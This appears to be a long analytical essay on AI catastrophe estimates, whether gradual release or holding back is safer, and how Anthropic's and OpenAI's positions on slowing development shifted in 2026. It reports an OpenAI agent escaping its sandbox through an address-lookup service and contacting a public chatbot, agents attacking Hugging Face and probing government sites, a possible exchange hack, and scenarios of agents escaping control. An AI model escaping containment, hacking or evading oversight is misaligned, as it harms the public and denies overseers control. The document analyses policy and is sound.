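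Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks society would lose little from a delay. In an interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, he said that people had barely begun to learn how to use existing models, and he expected the economy to keep benefiting from them for years if developers stopped training new ones. He acknowledged a real trade-off, since stronger models would do more. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. Anyone who shares her view would choose a value for avoiding delay near the top of the table, where even a 1% estimate is enough to favour holding back.

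### How confident someone needs to be

Most people are unsure about the premises. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability q that they hold. Release lowers the risk by 0.212p if they hold and raises it by 0.152p if they fail. On average, it lowers the risk if

0.212q > 0.152(1 − q),

which means that q must be more than about 42%. Again p makes no difference. A person who gives the premises an even chance and puts p at 10% faces an average risk of 6.5% under release and 6.8% under holding back. That is a very small advantage, and slightly different guesses about dR or dH would reverse it.

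If avoiding the delay is worth 1%, as before, the person can accept release with less confidence. At a p of 10% they need 14% confidence in the premises, and at 30% they need 33%. The confidence they need rises with p because the benefit of avoiding the delay becomes small compared with the risk, but it never exceeds 42%.

Someone with a very high catastrophe estimate and moderate faith in the premises should still prefer gradual release to holding back. Holding back is also very dangerous if the estimate is high, because people can then find the flaw only in the laboratory.

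### Counting one reason twice

The calculation assumes that p is the same whether or not the premises hold. But people often estimate a high probability of catastrophe because they reject the premises.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), Irving gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. This rough figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. He concludes that development should pause now.

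In his interview with Reed, Irving says he expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it, and all the evidence so far comes from before that shift. He saw a small version of the problem around 2022, when he worked on a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After his team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. He also says that a developer can try again after an experiment produces a weak model, but perhaps not after a serious failure of alignment. Irving thinks dR is low and r is high, which is partly why his estimate is 50%.

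Suppose two people agree that p, the probability that the AI has a dangerous flaw, is 20%, but disagree about the premises. The one who accepts the premises expects a 9.4% risk of catastrophe under gradual release, and the one who rejects them expects 16.6%. The second person might then argue against release by saying that the premises are false and that the risk of catastrophe is 16.6%. This counts the rejection of the premises twice, because the 16.6% already includes it. If this person accepted the premises, the estimate would be 9.4%.

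The same mistake can make people too optimistic. Boaz Barak argues in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that smaller failures will come first. Someone whose estimate is low because they agree with him can't use that estimate as further evidence that gradual release is safe.

To avoid double counting, people can separately estimate how likely a catastrophe is if nobody corrects the AI's flaws and how likely people are to correct them under each policy. A commenter on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, suggests a similar division between the risk if people do nothing and how far sustained effort could reduce it. These separate estimates can differ a lot from the headline figure. For example, someone who rejects the premises and gives a 50% estimate assuming gradual release has a p of 60%. If they came to accept the premises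 and changed nothing else, their 50% estimate would fall to 28%.

Even after separating the two questions, p may be higher if the premises fail. A sudden jump in capability, for example, could make it both harder to learn from earlier systems and more likely that the new one has a catastrophic flaw. Suppose p is 5% if the premises hold and 30% if they fail, and someone is 60% confident that they hold. Release then lowers the risk by 1.1 percentage points if the premises hold and raises it by 4.6 points if they fail, so on average it raises the risk by 1.2 points. With these numbers, release is safer only if the person is more than 81% confident in the premises. If they used only their average p of 15%, they might wrongly conclude that release is safer because 60% is more than 42%.

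This is probably the best argument for counting a high estimate against gradual release. It requires someone to believe that AI is more dangerous if the premises are false than if they are true, and a high average estimate doesn't show that they believe this.

Catastrophe could also be less likely if the premises are false. Barak allows that superintelligence might need a completely different approach from today's, in which case lessons from current systems might not carry over. But he says this should lead people to expect superintelligence later and to consider the current approach less risky. If p were 10% with the premises true and 5% with them false, 26% confidence in the premises would be enough to favour release. Whether p is higher or lower with the premises false depends on why they might fail. A jump caused by AI that rapidly improves itself would be dangerous in the near future,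 whereas the need for a method that nobody has found might put superintelligence decades away.

### The option of not building

Someone can accept all the premises and still object to building the system. At a p of 10%, gradual release leaves a 4.7% risk of catastrophe. This is lower than the 6.8% risk from holding back, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone should accept a 4.7% risk.

In its objection to OpenAI, the MIRI essay considers it obvious that if superintelligence has a "decent chance" of causing human extinction, people should wait until they know how to build it without that outcome. OpenAI says it treats safety as a science, and the essay replies that nobody is "obliged by scientific honor" to run an experiment that will probably kill everyone. The essay also objects that companies are taking this gamble without humanity's knowledge or consent, and says they should have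 to prove their plan is safe before going ahead.

This choice depends heavily on the estimate, even for someone who accepts the premises. If the premises hold and everyone could agree not to build the system, building it gradually would be worthwhile only if its value was more than 0.468p times the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Someone who puts the system's value at 5% of what would be destroyed should build if p is below 10.7%. If the premises fail, the safer way to build is to withhold the system from the public, and p has to be below 7.4%.

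In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine, and superintelligence might provide it. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people who already exist.

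Someone who expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if it goes well, would gain years of life on average from its development as long as the risk of dying from it is below 97%. One reader objected that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people now so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average years of life leave out something important.

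In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that the paper doesn't consider timing from an impersonal point of view that aims to minimise existential risk. He also warns that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The omission is large because, if future generations count, a catastrophe destroys far more than the lives of people alive today, while a delay of a few years does those generations very little harm. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

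People also disagree about what counts as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asks for the lowest probability of doom that would make developing AGI unacceptable, and one respondent answered 80%. This person thought AGI would probably still help people with poverty and ageing after they had lost control to it, and feared that a pause might become permanent. That would be an extraordinary answer from someone who takes doom to mean the death of everyone on Earth.

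If one company stops building AI, another may build it instead. Suppose a fairly careful company has a p of 10%, and a less careful rival with a p of 20% would take its place if it stopped. If the premises hold, the risk from gradual release is 4.7% if the company continues and 9.4% if the rival replaces it. Dario Amodei makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

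But every company can make this argument, including the less careful rival. It supports continuing only as long as the others would continue regardless, so it gives no reason to refuse an enforceable agreement that binds them all. Irving thinks persuading fewer than ten company heads and national leaders might be enough to slow development substantially, but says none of the company heads wants to hear arguments for slowing down unilaterally.

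Will MacAskill takes a position between building as usual and stopping. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes a view on which the risk of an AI takeover is between 1% and 40%, and the right response is to try nearly everything that helps, including ways to slow down. He notes that someone could logically believe in a 10% chance of ruin that only a global moratorium could reduce, but he doesn't know anyone who does. The people he knows with moderate estimates tend to think many smaller measures would help too.

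A commenter replied that these measures were very unlikely to reduce the risk to a comfortable level such as 0.1%. In the small model, even if the premises hold, gradual release reduces the risk to 0.1% only if p is below about 0.2%. Anyone who won't tolerate a risk above 0.1% needs much better safeguards than the model assumes, or has to wait for them.

### How much to spend on safety and how slowly to go

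Safeguards are worth more to people with higher catastrophe estimates. Suppose the premises hold, and better tools would raise the share of discovered flaws that people fix from 80% to 90%. Under gradual release, this would reduce the risk by 0.07 percentage points if p is 1%, and by 2 points if p is 30%. A government willing to spend $1 billion on the tools in the first case should, by the same standard, be willing to spend $30 billion in the second.

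*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, and that the list of worthwhile projects would be much the same at 99%. A commenter who works on setting priorities strongly disagreed, saying that a credible estimate would help to set budgets and decide how long companies should delay a release for testing and whether a government should fear an accident more than a rival's success.

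One reply was that people should care about how far they can change the risk, and that reducing it from 10% to 1% is as good as reducing it from 99% to 90%. According to the reply, both make the expected value of the future ten times greater, but that is true only of the second. Both do add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are equally good if survival is worth the same in each case. The post may be right that the list of projects wouldn't change much, but the commenter has the better argument about budgets and delays. A six-month delay that reduces the risk by a fifth is well worthwhile if the risk is 30%, but may not be if it is 0.1%.

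Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how slowly to develop AI. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. A regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed roughly 1% a month and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months.

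Gan takes his starting figure, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from an example by the AI Futures Project. One policy he considers reduces this to 8% by having the laboratory first devote everything to safety research, then follow the original path of development. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and everything they would have received in the first two.

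This also shows why asking for a person's catastrophe estimate can be misleading. The same person could answer 75% or 8% without contradicting themselves, depending on the policy they had in mind. More generally, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. The risk depends on how people build AI, so an estimate that already assumes one policy is a poor guide to choosing between policies.

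Gan's scenario can also show how the starting estimate affects the pace. Without safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, researchers have to halve the risk almost six times, and each halving takes about three months even if they use all the computing power. The first row of the table gives Gan's result. The other rows scale the danger down to match lower estimates and change nothing else.

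| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Final model's monthly risk without safety research, compared with the ceiling | Least time needed for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57 times | 17 months |
| 30% | 15 times | 11 months |
| 10% | 4.3 times | 6 months |
| 2% | 0.8 times | None |

Lowering the estimate from 75% to 10% makes the danger about 13 times smaller but shortens the safety research by only about two thirds, because halving the danger takes the same time whatever its size. A moderate estimate can therefore justify a substantial delay. At 2%, the risk stays below the ceiling without any safety research, so the ceiling gives no reason to slow down.

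The pace someone favors depends on more than their estimate of the risk. MacAskill, who has put the risk at 1% to 10%, leans towards thinking slightly faster progress now would be mildly good, though he says he keeps changing his mind. His reasons are that society would notice the problem earlier and that limited computing power would do more to slow the later period when AI improves itself. He still wants governments to be able to slow that period further.

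Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as his scenario assumes, the 17 months would become 34. The two promises together allow only 30 months for the whole of development, so the regulator would have to break one of them. With a starting estimate of 10%, the minimum would rise from six months to about 12, and the regulator could still keep both promises.

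## How developers' positions changed in 2026

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, after years of building and releasing ever stronger models. This change is a rough test of what drives such decisions. They might have reported higher catastrophe estimates if they had mainly become more afraid, whereas they would be more likely to talk about large steps and failures that people can't repair if they had stopped believing the premises behind gradual release.

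### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In January, Amodei (2026) was still warning against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He complained that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent and called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. By late July, he had joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

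On September 12, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. Eight weeks later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

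His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face. He accepted that it hurt nobody and did little damage, but he thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If progress ran at twice its old pace, agents could handle tasks 3 to 11 times as long by then.

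Both reasons bear on the premises of gradual release, because faster progress makes each step larger and a more capable group of agents makes a failure harder to repair. The attack may also have raised Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, since it revealed a serious fault, but he didn't give a higher estimate as a reason. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the risk at 15% to 25%. If his estimate was in that range in 2023, it didn't make him want to slow down then.

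Amodei says that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. He thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

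This suggests an explanation that the test didn't allow for. Delay is useful only if people learn something during it, and Amodei thinks they would now learn much more than before. Someone could agree with him without raising their catastrophe estimate or giving up any premise of gradual release, because better laboratory study makes holding back more attractive.

But the comparison with bacteria implies that safety lessons don't stay useful for long, if researchers learned so little from the models of 2023 about those of 2026. Faster progress could then make today's lessons obsolete sooner. Amodei could reply that AI changed in an important way when models began to act as agents, and that researchers can now study deception and cheating directly, though his critics doubt that this is enough.

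The essay proposed three measures. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working on site. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

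According to the Norwegian news report *KI-topp dypt bekymret* (Teknisk Ukeblad), Altman agreed to outside evaluators too, but his reason for slowing down was that society needed time to adjust. This casts doubt on the fourth premise, societal adaptation. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that laboratories might have to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

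### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and announced better security on August 18. The improvements failed on September 20. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got out of its test environment that day. The agent could still use a service that looks up website addresses, and it sent questions through that service to a public chatbot.

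On September 25 OpenAI published a report on the escape and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further by attacking it. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also stopped running its most capable models.

The escape was much less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI could still stop its models, so the failure was recoverable. (The research group Transluce reported that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.) The episode gives less support to the idea that developers can learn from failures, because an agent found another way out even after OpenAI had investigated the July attack and changed its defences.

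OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI's approach is still trial and error, but the trials now include training and internal use, and the company stops them when something goes wrong.

Altman had described a stricter rule ten days before the second pause. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said OpenAI shouldn't train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it will act as they intend. He called the July escape the company's biggest wake-up call. He also said AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sooner than he expected, which suggests that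 outsiders had little chance of preparing for such advances.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei published a sequel on November 30. He still opposed a pause and still denied that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, adding that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

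Amodei proposed a law that would limit the pace of development and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement but still let the company train the new model.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

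The 14-day wait gives Anthropic's staff a chance to find a flaw before the model can pass it on to its successor. In July, OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack's peak to discover that its own agents were responsible. A two-week wait would have been long enough to notice that failure but would have left only about five days to understand it, and staff would miss any fault that takes months to appear.

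In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians from a model with a wide range of results.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
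| 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay gains little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The waiting period applies again with each new model, so even 14 days can add up.

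A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies would give outsiders a way to check whether a delay was real.

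Anthropic is voluntarily slowing the training of models and their use in research, where a flaw could spread before any release. Neither measure prevents the company from releasing a finished model.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI also published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but within limits. Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive threshold.

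Altman and Brockman want all the leading laboratories to limit how much smarter than people AI can get, so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

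Much of this is still iterative deployment. OpenAI would continue to build stronger systems in stages and use its experience to decide how far to go. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends making policy the same way, by agreeing on safeguards now, "learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might keep some models in secure settings.

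A company that learns by releasing models finds out about some dangers after release. Under the new proposal, it would need evidence that its safeguards were adequate before passing a threshold, and would have to wait if it didn't know whether they were. In 2025, Miles Brundage had worried about roughly the reverse, that companies would keep releasing models until somebody proved that a danger was imminent.

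Thresholds keep steps small only if a company has to stop near each one and test its safeguards before going on. Suppose the thresholds are 100, 110 and 120 on some scale of ability, and a company has a model at 99. Without that requirement, it could train a new model that reaches 119 and pass two thresholds at once.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the scale. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity can improve smoothly while a dangerous ability appears suddenly, just as a small fall in an AI's error rate can make it much better at finishing long tasks. A limit on perplexity would therefore need to be combined with direct tests of what a model can do.

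Altman and Brockman also warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than asking for safer steps, because a company could fix every fault it found in a series of models and still have to stop if the next one would be too hard for people to understand.

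OpenAI's proposal is probably best understood as iterative deployment with a condition. Between thresholds the company could keep learning from use, but at each threshold it would have to hold back until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. The condition doesn't have much force yet. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, and Constantin points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it or what would happen if one didn't.

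### Critics who want to stop

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he wants American companies to resume, but to go as slowly as they can without losing. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, he doubts a purely domestic slowdown can make the risk very small.

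He mainly denies the premise that developers can learn what they need from failures in time to act on it. He supports more evaluators and longer waiting periods, which would help but wouldn't give researchers the years he thinks they need. He also doubts that rules based on capability thresholds are the best approach for now and prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements about whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI's thresholds would face the same difficulty.

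Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when nobody in the car knows where the edge is. He says that slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough and that the driver has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he concludes that the 50 km/h figure was too generous to Amodei and that 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

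He supports this with a calculation. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and no progress happens during each 14-day wait, Anthropic's promise would delay the escape by 84 days. Both assumptions favour Anthropic. Lifland's estimates of two to four weeks are shorter, but they concern the automation of work rather than a loss of control.

Häggström denies that people will get a usable warning before a failure they can't recover from. People who believe in gradual release expect smaller failures to reveal the danger, and slowing down does help if that happens early enough to stop. Without such a warning, slowing down only delays the failure a little. Amodei's best answer is that research during a slowdown would help to make the dangers clearer. But that is also an argument for stopping development until they are clear, unless researchers can learn what they need only by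 building stronger models.

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if nobody else does, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it. The commenter who recalled Amodei's estimates disagrees, because a less careful rival might build AI instead. That objection omits the possibility that stopping would persuade others. Häggström's preferred policy is to stop and raise awareness, so he isn't relying only on Anthropic's withdrawal.

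### Estimates or premises

The reasons developers gave in public mostly concern the premises behind gradual release. Amodei worried about faster progress and larger failures, Pachocki about monitoring, and Altman about society's need for time. None of them said they had changed their mind because their estimate of catastrophe had risen.

Their estimates may still have risen. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in September, after a colleague at Anthropic resigned over similar concerns. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) links his estimate to the speed of AI progress. News of fast progress can therefore both raise someone's estimate and make them doubt that steps are small. Amodei would also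 be unlikely to cite a higher estimate as his reason, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers do.

Public statements serve other purposes too. Critics of the July statement accused its signatories of seeking rules that would favour their own companies, and pointed out that the industry could stop without asking the government. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) doubts Amodei's motives and suggests the slowdown was never meant to succeed. President Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", so calling for government action carried little risk of a strict slowdown soon.

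Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its position than statements are. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay both gave competitors time to catch up, although OpenAI had security problems to fix in any case. But only two companies and a handful of people are involved, and the faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face came in the same summer, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. A better test would compare the same people's estimates from before and after that summer, with separate figures for what they expected if development slowed and if it didn't.
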